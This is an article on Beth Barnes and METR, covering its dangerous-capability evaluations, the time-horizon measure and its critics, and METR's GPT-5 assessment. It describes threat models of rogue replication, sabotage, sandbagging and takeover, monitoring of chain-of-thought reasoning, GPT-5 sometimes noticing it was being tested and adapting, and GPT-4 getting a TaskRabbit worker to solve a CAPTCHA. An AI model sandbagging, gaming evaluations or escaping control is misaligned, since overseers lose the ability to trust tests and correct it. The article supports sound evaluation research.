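# Beth Barnes's posts on X (@BethMayBarnes) about evaluating autonomous AI

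## Beth Barnes, METR and the account up to 2024

Beth Barnes is the founder and chief executive of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do without human help. She posts on X as @BethMayBarnes, under the display name Elizabeth Barnes, about what the newest AI agents can do and how people outside AI companies can know this. An agent here is a model with tools, such as a command line, that runs in a loop so it can work through a task of many steps by itself.

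She had worked in the AI industry before she took up the question. According to METR's staff biography, *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. At OpenAI she helped to develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people want from them) before release. She also studied scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI work that they cannot easily check. One candidate method was debate, where AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Her homepage, a copy of which appears in Longterm Wiki's *Beth Barnes*, lists her write-up of the "obfuscated arguments" problem, a weakness in schemes of this type, among her research.

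In the summer of 2022 she left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group under the researcher Paul Christiano. ARC hired Barnes and incubated a new team, ARC Evals, to explore independent testing of advanced models, according to announcements collected in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. In September 2023, Business Standard reports, the team announced that it would become a separate organisation. It took the name METR that December. Barnes was its head of research in 2024 and is now its chief executive.

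### What METR means by an evaluation

Barnes's fullest explanation of the work from these years is *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a long July 2024 conversation with Daniel Filan for his podcast AXRP. Filan asked what makes something an evaluation rather than just another benchmark. Barnes did not care much about the word, but thought the direction of the reasoning mattered. A benchmark is usually a data set, and its makers often have some abstract ability in mind, or nothing very specific. METR starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI system could cause serious harm, and works backwards to an experiment that would give as much evidence as possible about whether a given model could cause harm that way.

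One example is autonomous replication, in which a model gets hold of money and computers, copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control. It would need processors powerful enough to run a large model, and if a government were trying to stop it, it might have to pay criminals for access to servers. The testers then turn that activity into a task they can code and repeat, which makes it less realistic because they can't let a model deal with real criminals. The most faithful version might run for weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing. METR therefore also builds shorter, cheaper tasks, in larger numbers to reduce the role of luck, and would eventually like to replace these with quick tests of the few steps that decide success. Barnes described the process as a chain from real-world harm to measurable score, and the work consists largely of finding out which steps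 in it might fail.

Barnes's objection to testing the decisive skill directly, which would be much simpler, was that nobody knows which skill it is. People who build benchmarks tend to pick questions that human workers can label quickly or that they can scrape from the internet, which selects against the things that are hard for models. Models have repeatedly passed tests that seemed to require general intelligence by solving them in some other way. A medical exam, for example, is a fair guide to how good a doctor a person will be, but a much worse guide for a model.

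Whole tasks, though, give noisy results. An Anthropic research engineer scored zero on one of METR's tasks because they spent the whole session on an ambitious approach that didn't work. That score isn't good evidence that the engineer lacked the ability, and a model's zero can be just as misleading. To guard against this, METR's testers first tune prompts and tools on a practice set of tasks until the model no longer fails for silly reasons, and only then run it on a separate set that they have not tuned for.

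METR focused mainly on two threat models in 2024. The first was autonomy, a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself and adapt. This was also the subject of the team's first public report, as Barnes explained in *ARC Evals new report* when it came out. She argued for starting there because a model will be able to do great damage with money, memory and contact between its copies before it can do the same damage without them. If a model can't do that damage even with those resources, she reasoned, a whole class of worse scenarios is some way off. The second threat model was AI research, because a model that greatly sped up AI development could quickly bring every other danger closer. Barnes told Filan that calling this a threat model was, strictly, "a type error", since faster research is a reason to leave a wider safety margin rather than a harm in itself. She added that her colleagues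 saw the matter somewhat differently. METR left biological weapons to people with the expertise.

The weak point of any such test is elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. A failure proves little if a better prompt would have turned it into a success, and Barnes admitted that she knew of no systematic way to rule this out. She thought it implausible that the models of 2024 were failing on purpose to look harmless. Such a model would have to plot within the computation behind a single word, at a level far beyond what it could manage when it wrote out its reasoning at length. Abilities had also grown fairly steadily from one model to the next, so if one was plotting, either its predecessors were too or nobody had noticed a sudden jump. She expected the argument to weaken as models improved.

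### GPT-4 and Claude: pilots, not audits

The team did its first well-known work before it was called METR. OpenAI approached the team as part of the red teaming of GPT-4, in which outside experts try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model before its release. Anthropic gave the team early access to a version of its model Claude.

GPT-4 at that stage could hardly use a web browser. The testers expected software to fix this soon, and if every task had failed at the browser, they would have learned only that the model couldn't use one. So a person acted as the model's browser, following fixed rules. The model could ask for a description of the page or tell the person to click a button or type some text. When the model referred to text that did not exist, the testers corrected it, because they thought that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) would fix this fault too. They wanted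 to see whether the model would then complete the task easily or fail at the next obstacle, and it failed. Barnes accepted Filan's reading of the result as a soft upper bound, meaning that the model could not do the frightening things even with a little human help.

In the best-known result of the exercise, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Barnes was surprised that everyone focused on it, because the testers had more or less been "just messing around" and had not meant to demonstrate a capability. Filan also recalled that the testers had given the model a hint that the worker might be useful, and Barnes confirmed that it was something like that. The episode is therefore weak evidence of independent planning.

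The larger limits concern access. OpenAI's system card, published with the model, acknowledged that the team had worked on early versions, could not fine-tune them and never had the public version, which could take in more text at once and solved problems better. METR later quoted this passage at length in a clarification of its role, written because people had come to think of it as an auditor. It asked readers not to regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. All of it took place under non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The companies made no formal commitment to let the findings influence release, and METR did not have the access that a proper evaluation needs.

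Barnes told Filan that she was confused about why there had been so much confusion. The team's earlier website partly explains it. ARC Evals said there that it "currently partner[ed] with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their AI systems", and it raised the idea of one day certifying companies that met voluntary safety standards, so a reader could reasonably have taken this for oversight. By October 2024 Barnes was trying hard to correct that impression. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk to AI safety researchers, she said that "no one else should be like, METR's got it covered" (Barnes, 2024). If METR found something alarming in a test, it had no authority to warn the public, though it might alert government agencies with a legal right to know.

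Barnes had also signed a release when she left OpenAI that barred her from disparaging the company and from revealing that the non-disparagement clause existed. She told Filan that she had thought it didn't cover true and reasonable statements, and that she had more or less forgotten about it. She had also sold her OpenAI shares in 2023. She pointed out that the clause probably mattered less than the NDAs, which already covered anything she knew from her time at OpenAI or from METR's work with the company. The clause added a restriction only on comments about public information, though such comments are much of what a person posts on X.

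### Where safety frameworks came from

A test result has no effect unless someone has decided in advance how to respond to it. From late 2022, Barnes, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk discussed what an AI company should commit to. They first considered a safety case, in which the company would argue that its system is safe and reviewers would examine the argument. Later they moved towards a standard that would specify which tests to run, when to run them, and which precautions the results would require.

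That second version proved too rigid because the companies differed too much. Google already had teams and isolated machines for protecting sensitive data, while OpenAI would have had to build them up. A rule that fitted everyone either needed many exceptions or was far stricter than necessary. So the group settled for letting each company set its own red lines, hoping that outside pressure would tighten them over time. The result was the safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and DeepMind followed with their own, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 more companies promised to write one.

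METR now writes that it "prototyped an approach" on which many developers have since built policies. Barnes was a little more careful. She thought the central idea, a commitment not to scale up a model past a stated line, came mostly from her group, but she allowed that Anthropic might have developed some of it independently, and she was not sure when Christiano had begun talking to people there. Both accounts come from METR's side, but it seems safe to accept that METR had a large part in it.

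She also criticised the results. She knew Anthropic's policy best, had been most involved with it, and liked its hard conditions for stopping. OpenAI seemed to her to be promising good security in its section on the subject, but she wanted a promise to stop if security fell short. Most of all, she wanted every company to state clearly when it would stop.

A red line also needs a test that gives warning early enough. Barnes saw two ways to build one. Testers can define the dangerous level and set the test some margin below it, or they can build the hardest test they are confident still comes before the danger, and make it harder as they learn more. Either way, they need a scale on which a step means the same near the bottom as near the top, and in 2024 she considered the lack of such a scale the biggest bottleneck in the field. One candidate she mentioned to Filan was how long a task takes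 a human, which METR turned into its "time horizon" the following year.

Her October talk showed how unsettled the measurements still were. METR had collected 44 working days of human experts' attempts at AI research tasks, for comparison with the models, and Barnes showed two graphs of the data, one she would choose to reassure people and one to scare them. In the reassuring graph, the humans start slowly and keep climbing, while an older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet levels off. The frightening graph uses the newer version. It also splits the model's eight hours into half-hour attempts and counts only the best, which accounts for most of the difference. Counting only the best attempt is fair if a task has a clear score and a failed attempt has no consequences, but she did not know what fraction of real work is like that. She felt "pretty fine" about models that could not do what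 a person does in a day, and would probably have extended this to weeks.

### The account

METR announces its results through its own account, @METR_Evals. Barnes posts her own judgement as @BethMayBarnes, and it can differ from METR's, as her disagreement with colleagues over AI research as a threat model shows. She described METR to Filan as closer to the people who measure the air quality in a chicken barn than to those who write angry letters about it. An organisation that wants that reputation has reason to keep its official statements dry, and Barnes has more room for opinion on her personal account.

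Her audience on X is small. An aggregator's profile of the account showed about 6,200 followers in October 2026, though TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2026) had named her one of the hundred most influential people in AI that August. Most readers see her posts when others quote them.

The record of Barnes's posts is patchy. Few of the originals are publicly readable, and the quotations found so far all date from after 2024. This account of her views in 2023 and 2024 therefore relies on the interview, the talk and METR's publications. Any posts she made when GPT-4 came out or when Anthropic published its policy are missing from the record.

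## The time-horizon results of March 2025 and the dispute over them

In March 2025 METR proposed the kind of common scale Barnes had found missing the year before. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then worked out the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. They called that length the agent's 50% time horizon. Barnes is one of the paper's authors.

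### How METR computes a time horizon

The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a METR collection of tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours, and seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems in machine learning. In one eight-hour task, the agent has to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. A program scores every result.

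METR then paid professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and timed their work. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times. Each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every run as a success or a failure.

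Agents nearly always succeed at the shortest tasks and nearly always fail at the longest. If one plots success against the logarithm of human time, the points fall roughly along an S-shaped curve, and METR fits a logistic function to them:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* and *β* are the fitted parameters. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h*/*t*)^*β*.

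Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent completes two thirds of the tasks that take people 30 minutes and one third of those that take two hours. Its odds of success are 2 on the shorter tasks and ½ on the longer ones, so (*h*/30)^*β* = 2 and (*h*/120)^*β* = ½. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 4^*β* = 4, so *β* is 1 and *h*, the 50% horizon, is 60 minutes. (METR fits the results on all tasks at once, not just two points.) An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/*β*), or 15 minutes. With the same *h* and a *β* of 0.86, it would be 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

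### From one hour to the end of the suite

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's latest model, had a horizon of 59 minutes, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Between the two models, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months; the current version of the paper gives 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. If that trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The current version also includes OpenAI's o3, whose 110-minute horizon is above the trend, and Kwa and colleagues thought progress might have sped up since 2024. They trusted the growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

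A year later, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists time horizons of about three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper limit on its time horizon, and few were left because the longest took people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks are expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and that person might have to quit their job to do it.

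METR published an extended suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which Barnes again co-wrote. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the results, which is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about one working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they deserve some caution.

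### What Barnes said about the graph

Barnes interpreted the 2025 result in a thread on X, parts of which a commenter copied into an online discussion of the paper. She wrote that the trend suggests that within about five years, AI systems will be able to do almost any software or research engineering task that takes a professional a few days, as well as "a non-trivial fraction of multi-year projects". She also acknowledged that human times vary enormously with expertise and familiarity, so METR had chosen as its reference a new hire or contractor who has the right background but has never seen the problem or codebase.

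She also gave a reason why the graph might understate the models' abilities. METR had timed only successful human attempts, and many attempts failed. If METR scored its human testers as it scores models, their time horizon would be about one hour, roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. She thought the one-hour figure was probably much too low because of how METR paid people. A reply in the same discussion, apparently from someone on the project, explained that testers often gave up on a long task to try for speed bonuses on others.

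In their May 2025 article *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised METR's technical report but complained that METR's blog and tweets had dropped its qualifications. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that many people took the study to mean that AI would replace most workers within five years, when it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported that by April 2026 Wall Street investors were also studying METR's chart.

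Barnes and David Rein, a co-author of the paper, discussed this in 2026 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk; The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading* is an edited transcript. Rein said they had wanted a single axis for comparing models as far apart as GPT-2 and the newest ones. With ordinary benchmarks, models soon score near the top, researchers write a harder test, and nobody can say how much harder it is. Barnes, who had already complained to Filan about cheaply made questions, added that benchmark makers also look for questions that current models fail. These often fall in odd gaps in what models have learned, so a later leap in scores may have little to do with general progress. She wanted a measure that people could interpret and that might follow a predictable trend. She admitted that treating difficulty as one variable was "a massive simplification",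 since suitably qualified people often differed threefold in how long they took.

Rein and Barnes both warned against taking the hours literally. Rein said that anyone who concludes that Opus 4.6 can do any task that takes them 12 hours at work is almost certainly overestimating it, because a contractor without their background might need weeks for the same task. Barnes said that if a new hire needs a month of training before they can work independently, the job has a time horizon of one month, even if each piece of it is short. She said that people on Twitter were "saying wild things" and that the caveats were often left out. She was reasonably confident about "hill-climbable" tasks, where a clear score tells the agent whether each change has helped, and much less sure about work that takes a lot of effort to check. Even so, she put the chance that AI would start improving itself autonomously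 that year at a low single-digit percentage, which she considered too high to ignore. She thought AI could be overhyped now and still become a massive deal.

### Are the tasks and the people representative?

Witkin made the most detailed case against the benchmark in *Against the METR graph*. His best evidence comes from METR itself, which had scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" common in real work, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin thought this should have been the headline result.

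The paper reports that models improved at a similar rate on the messy and clean halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. But Witkin's point is about the level of performance, not the rate of improvement, and there he seems right. Even the messier tasks are tidier than most jobs, because a program can score them and no other agents get in the way. On a small set of real issues from METR's own repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. So what METR calls a one-hour task might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes.

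Witkin also criticized how METR measured the time humans took to complete tasks. METR had about three successful attempts per task, recruited people mainly through its employees' contacts, and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. The last complaint is weaker than it looks, because he also reports large bonuses for speed, which seem to have made people give up early. The recruitment does matter. Barnes said in the interview that METR's contacts did better on RE-Bench than outsiders with more years of experience. But fast testers make tasks look shorter, which would lower the models' horizons.

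If every task took twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the trend line would shift by one doubling time, about seven months, without getting steeper. In January 2026 METR published a note on the measure's limitations, in which one of the paper's main authors wrote that random errors in the human times hardly affect the result, since the tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000. The author was more worried about a point from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. That seems a more serious problem than anything in Witkin's account of the sample.

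He also found that about a third of the HCAST task families he could trace had public solutions, which models might have memorised. Barnes accepted that models had probably trained on similar material, but she would be surprised if memorisation explained everything, because many of the tasks are odd, one-off problems.

### Fourteen tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, focuses on the range between one and four hours, where the best models' horizons fell that year. Only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours and none of the six between two and four, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The fitted curve passed between these results and put the model's horizon at 59 minutes. An AI company that trained its model on cybersecurity contests for ordinary commercial reasons could therefore raise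 the model's horizon on the graph a lot.

The essay's author also suspected that the logistic formula produces the exponential trend more or less by itself. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that a deliberately crude alternative curve gave an exponential too. In their view, the trend arises because the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while the models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. The essay's author came to think that the choice of curve didn't matter much. But the reply also shows how much the horizons depend on the conversion of scores into hours. Another commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5, though it scored 75% on the tasks and GPT-5 scored 70%.

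METR largely conceded that it had too few tasks. The January author called the number of tasks originally fine but "now becoming a problem", and gave Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in 2026. It also had to correct its fitting procedure, which Barnes explained in the interview had penalised steep curves. This did little harm while data were plentiful, but it shifted the 50% point once models neared the top of the suite. She thought the error was small compared with the uncertainty, which was about a factor of two in each direction, and concluded that one should look at the data on a graph before trusting complicated statistics.

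### Why 50%?

When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, some commentators worried that it had broken the graph. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95% success. He argued that reliability was the main problem with generative AI, and a 50% success threshold does not measure it.

Barnes had a partial answer when the host raised the same objection in the interview. For almost every task, a given model either succeeds every time or fails every time, so the 50% is the share of tasks at that length that it can do, not its chance of success on each one. Someone who has learned which jobs a model handles can therefore get a success rate well above 50%. But Marcus's worry still applies to someone who gives the model an unfamiliar job, because they don't know whether it can do it. Rein thought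 an even lower bar, perhaps 10%, might be a useful early warning, because a company can train a model on its occasional successes until they become regular.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because, according to the January note, that would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. The published 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks.

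Marcus also objected that the graph covers only software, and that few things keep doubling forever. METR had already found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The January author warned that changing one assumption in a prominent forecast, about how the trend will speed up, moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

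### Evidence from real work

METR's own studies give the critics some support. In a randomised trial published in July 2025, with Barnes and Rein as co-authors, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 issues in open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed AI tools, though they believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Follow-up data in early 2026 suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

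In August 2025 METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real software tasks. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but on manual review none of it was ready to use. Later agents did better. Barnes said in the 2026 interview that maintainers would reject about half of the agent solutions that pass SWE-bench, a standard test built from real software issues. Maintainers also reject some human code, so it is fairer to say that they accepted agents' code at about half the human rate. According to the transcript, Rein added that the rate was rising.

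OpenAI has since released figures from its own research staff. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites such data as proof that METR's graph badly overstates what agents can do, since succeeding half the time on tasks of around three hours is far short of doing tasks that take a working week.

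The gap is real, but the two sets of hours may not be comparable. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how fast its own staff work, METR's experience with its own code suggests that a contractor might need 15 to 54 hours for a three-hour task, a range that includes a working week. This is a guess based on one small experiment, but it fits with what METR found when it looked inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's November 2026 report that the company had made about two years' progress in one year.

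Some of the gap probably comes from judgement, which METR's first suite hardly tested. The November update added tasks that test it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new AI evaluations, as its own researchers do, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

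## Barnes's comments on GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Barnes wrote that there was both good and bad news. The good news was that METR had tested GPT-5 more meaningfully than any earlier model, thanks to better access and methods. METR had "substantial evidence" that the model posed no catastrophic risk by acting autonomously or escaping control. She called the work a pilot and thought OpenAI should get "a bunch of credit" for sharing sensitive information. *GPT-5s Are Alive* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes this part at greatest length.

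Only fragments of the bad news in Barnes's comments survive. The weekly AI newsletter Transformer quotes her in its edition *GPT-5 is no slowdown*: "Capability improvement trends are rapid, and GPT-5 is somewhat above-trend." Transformer's writer took this to mean that models would manage tasks lasting several days within a couple of years. The writer also reported Barnes's warning that we are not on track to "safely handle" them, but quoted only those two words of it.

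Neither source names the platform, but the comments were very probably posts on X. Mowshowitz credits them to "Elizabeth Barnes (METR)", and her display name on X is Elizabeth Barnes.

### What METR was looking for

METR spent three weeks before the release testing gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, summarises the work. METR tested whether the model could do harm in any of three ways.

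One was by automating AI research, for which METR set the bar at making researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI. METR explained why this bar is so high in its next report, on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Checking and correcting a model's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require a model that people hardly have to check.

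Another was rogue replication, in which a model keeps itself running outside human control. METR regards this and the automation of research as precursors to an AI takeover, and thinks the overall takeover risk is probably low as long as models can do neither.

The last was sabotage. A model might undermine the development of later AI systems or mislead researchers about its abilities by failing tests on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

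METR tentatively concluded that all three were unlikely. It also thought they would probably remain unlikely after one more improvement as large as the step from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to GPT-5. METR needed that margin because it had evaluated GPT-5 late. OpenAI's staff can use a model, and thieves can steal it, well before its public release, so if METR had found a serious danger, the best time to take precautions would already have passed.

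### Why the extra information mattered

When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability, or it may be failing deliberately. In 2024 Barnes thought deliberate failure was implausible, partly because the models of that time could hardly plot without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5 writes out a long chain of thought before it acts, which it could use to plot, but METR can read that reasoning.

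METR used an automated monitor, built on a smaller OpenAI model, to check the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. When METR's staff read some of the reasoning, they found that GPT-5 sometimes considered whether it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. It once correctly named the METR task it was working on, but at other times it guessed the wrong evaluator. METR also wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that some of the reasoning was hard to interpret and might be hiding something important. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that GPT-5 thought about the purpose of its tests so often that it was hard to tell real honesty from an effort to pass.

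Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the model has no incentive to censor it. If OpenAI had penalised suspicious reasoning during training, GPT-5 might have learned to leave it out. METR asked OpenAI whether it had done this, and OpenAI answered that it had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

This was one item on what METR calls its assurance checklist. OpenAI also stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. Without this assurance, a low score might only mean that OpenAI had trained the model to do badly at that kind of task. OpenAI said the abilities METR measured were in line with the increase in training compute, which makes a hidden leap in some untested skill less likely. It also said it knew of no prompting technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the results, so METR's testers had probably not missed an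 easy gain. Finally, it said it had no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main findings, which matters because a company runs many tests that outsiders never see.

METR had almost none of this in 2023. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR described the evaluation as a big step forward but said it would need considerable work to extend to more capable models.

### Two hours and seventeen minutes

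METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (OpenAI rounds this to 2 hours 15 minutes), with a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to four and a half hours. The 50% horizon for o3 was about an hour and a half. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's horizon was 26 minutes.

Mowshowitz understood METR to mean that it would start to worry if a model's 50% horizon reached around 40 hours or its 80% horizon reached around 8 hours. He understood that it would also worry about a large new capability or signs that a model was disguising its reasoning. GPT-5's horizons were each about one-eighteenth of the threshold.

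The estimate was probably somewhat low, because some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent did not have. A commenter in *tdko's shortform*, an online discussion thread, puts GPT-5's horizon at 161 minutes without these spurious failures. When METR later left out seven problematic tasks, the horizon rose by about 28%, which would make it roughly 175 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased, since it had looked for faults only in failed runs. GPT-5 might also have done better with a larger token budget, the limit on how much text a model may process on a task. But METR was confident that GPT-5's failures on at least seven tasks were genuine, so the tests could still show a limit to its abilities.

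In January 2026 METR published a table that lists GPT-5's horizon as 214 minutes, 56% more than the original estimate. The model was the same, but METR had enlarged its set of tasks. If METR had also repaired or dropped all the faulty tasks by then, that would explain about half of the increase, and the new tasks presumably account for the rest. The new figure is within the original confidence interval and far below 40 hours, so it does not change METR's conclusion about GPT-5.

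### Was GPT-5 above the trend?

Barnes called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend", while OpenAI, in its summary, described METR's estimate as consistent with the long-term trend. The two descriptions are compatible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, as they had since 2019, the best model's horizon in August would have been about 1 hour 40 minutes. If they had doubled about every four months, the faster rate METR had seen since 2024, it would have been about two and a half hours. GPT-5's horizon was between these two figures, above the long-term trend but well within the margin of error.

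The same arithmetic shows why Barnes could be reassured about GPT-5 but worried about later models. Going from 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours takes just over four doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would reach 40 hours around the start of 2028, and at four months, around the end of 2026. METR could clear GPT-5 by a wide margin, but its argument would stop working in less than two and a half years.

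Later results suggest that the faster rate was closer to the truth. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected a worst case for OpenAI's models of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was at 16 hours the following month, and according to The Information, the best models have since reached roughly 40 hours, a working week. These figures come from different task sets and a different company, so the comparison is loose, but none suggests that Barnes exaggerated the speed.

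Her claim that we are not on track to handle such models is harder to check, because a time horizon doesn't measure anyone's safeguards. The best support for it comes from METR's own methods. METR admitted that it had taken no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging and that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined its tests. It relied on GPT-5 not being capable enough to do this undetected. As models approach dangerous levels, METR expects to need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including training the model further to reveal abilities it might be hiding.

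### How far can one trust OpenAI's answers?

METR could not independently confirm much of what OpenAI told it. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, which used a very similar checklist, METR said it had not verified the answers and was assuming they were true. OpenAI also had a say in what METR published. Lucas Sato, replying for METR in an online discussion of the GPT-5 report, said METR had redacted details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought company review was reasonable for a public document not meant as "a robust formal oversight artifact". METR takes no payment for these evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts model access and tokens from the companies.

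The answers could mislead even if they were true, because several of them describe only what OpenAI knew. A company that has not looked for contradictory evidence can truthfully say it knows of none, and having "no particular reason to expect" a problem is weaker assurance than a test that finds none.

Still, the three conclusions depend to different degrees on what OpenAI told METR. For automated research and rogue replication, METR mainly argues that GPT-5 was nowhere near capable enough. OpenAI's answers would have to be badly wrong to close an eighteenfold gap, and such a large discrepancy between the tests and real use would probably have become obvious once millions of people had the model. For sabotage, METR relied much more on the model reasoning it could read and on OpenAI's account of the training, because a model that is good at hiding its abilities is also good at making the tests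 look reassuring.

METR seems to have reached a similar view. It dropped sabotage as a general category from its next report because it had trouble deciding which kinds to cover and thought a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer. So Barnes's claim of "substantial evidence" is well supported for the first two dangers but less so for the third.

### The argument about a slowdown

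GPT-5 was received so poorly that some commentators declared the end of rapid progress. François Fleuret of Meta wrote that "just scaling up is coming to an end", and Marcus saw diminishing returns. Transformer's writer was also unimpressed at first, but later used Barnes's comments to argue that this reaction was a mistake. The leaps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had each used about 100 times more computing power in the first stage of training, and a researcher who had worked on GPT-5 confirmed that GPT-5 had not. OpenAI had aimed for a cheap and useful product, and METR's measurements still rose at the expected pace.

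Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, could test this argument unusually well because he had made a prediction in advance. He explains in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that his model had forecast a horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, and the result fell comfortably within his range. He saw no reason to change his estimate that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2033. He also thought that GPT-5 was strong evidence against very fast progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. He argued that GPT-5 should have been a sudden leap if that method could produce them.

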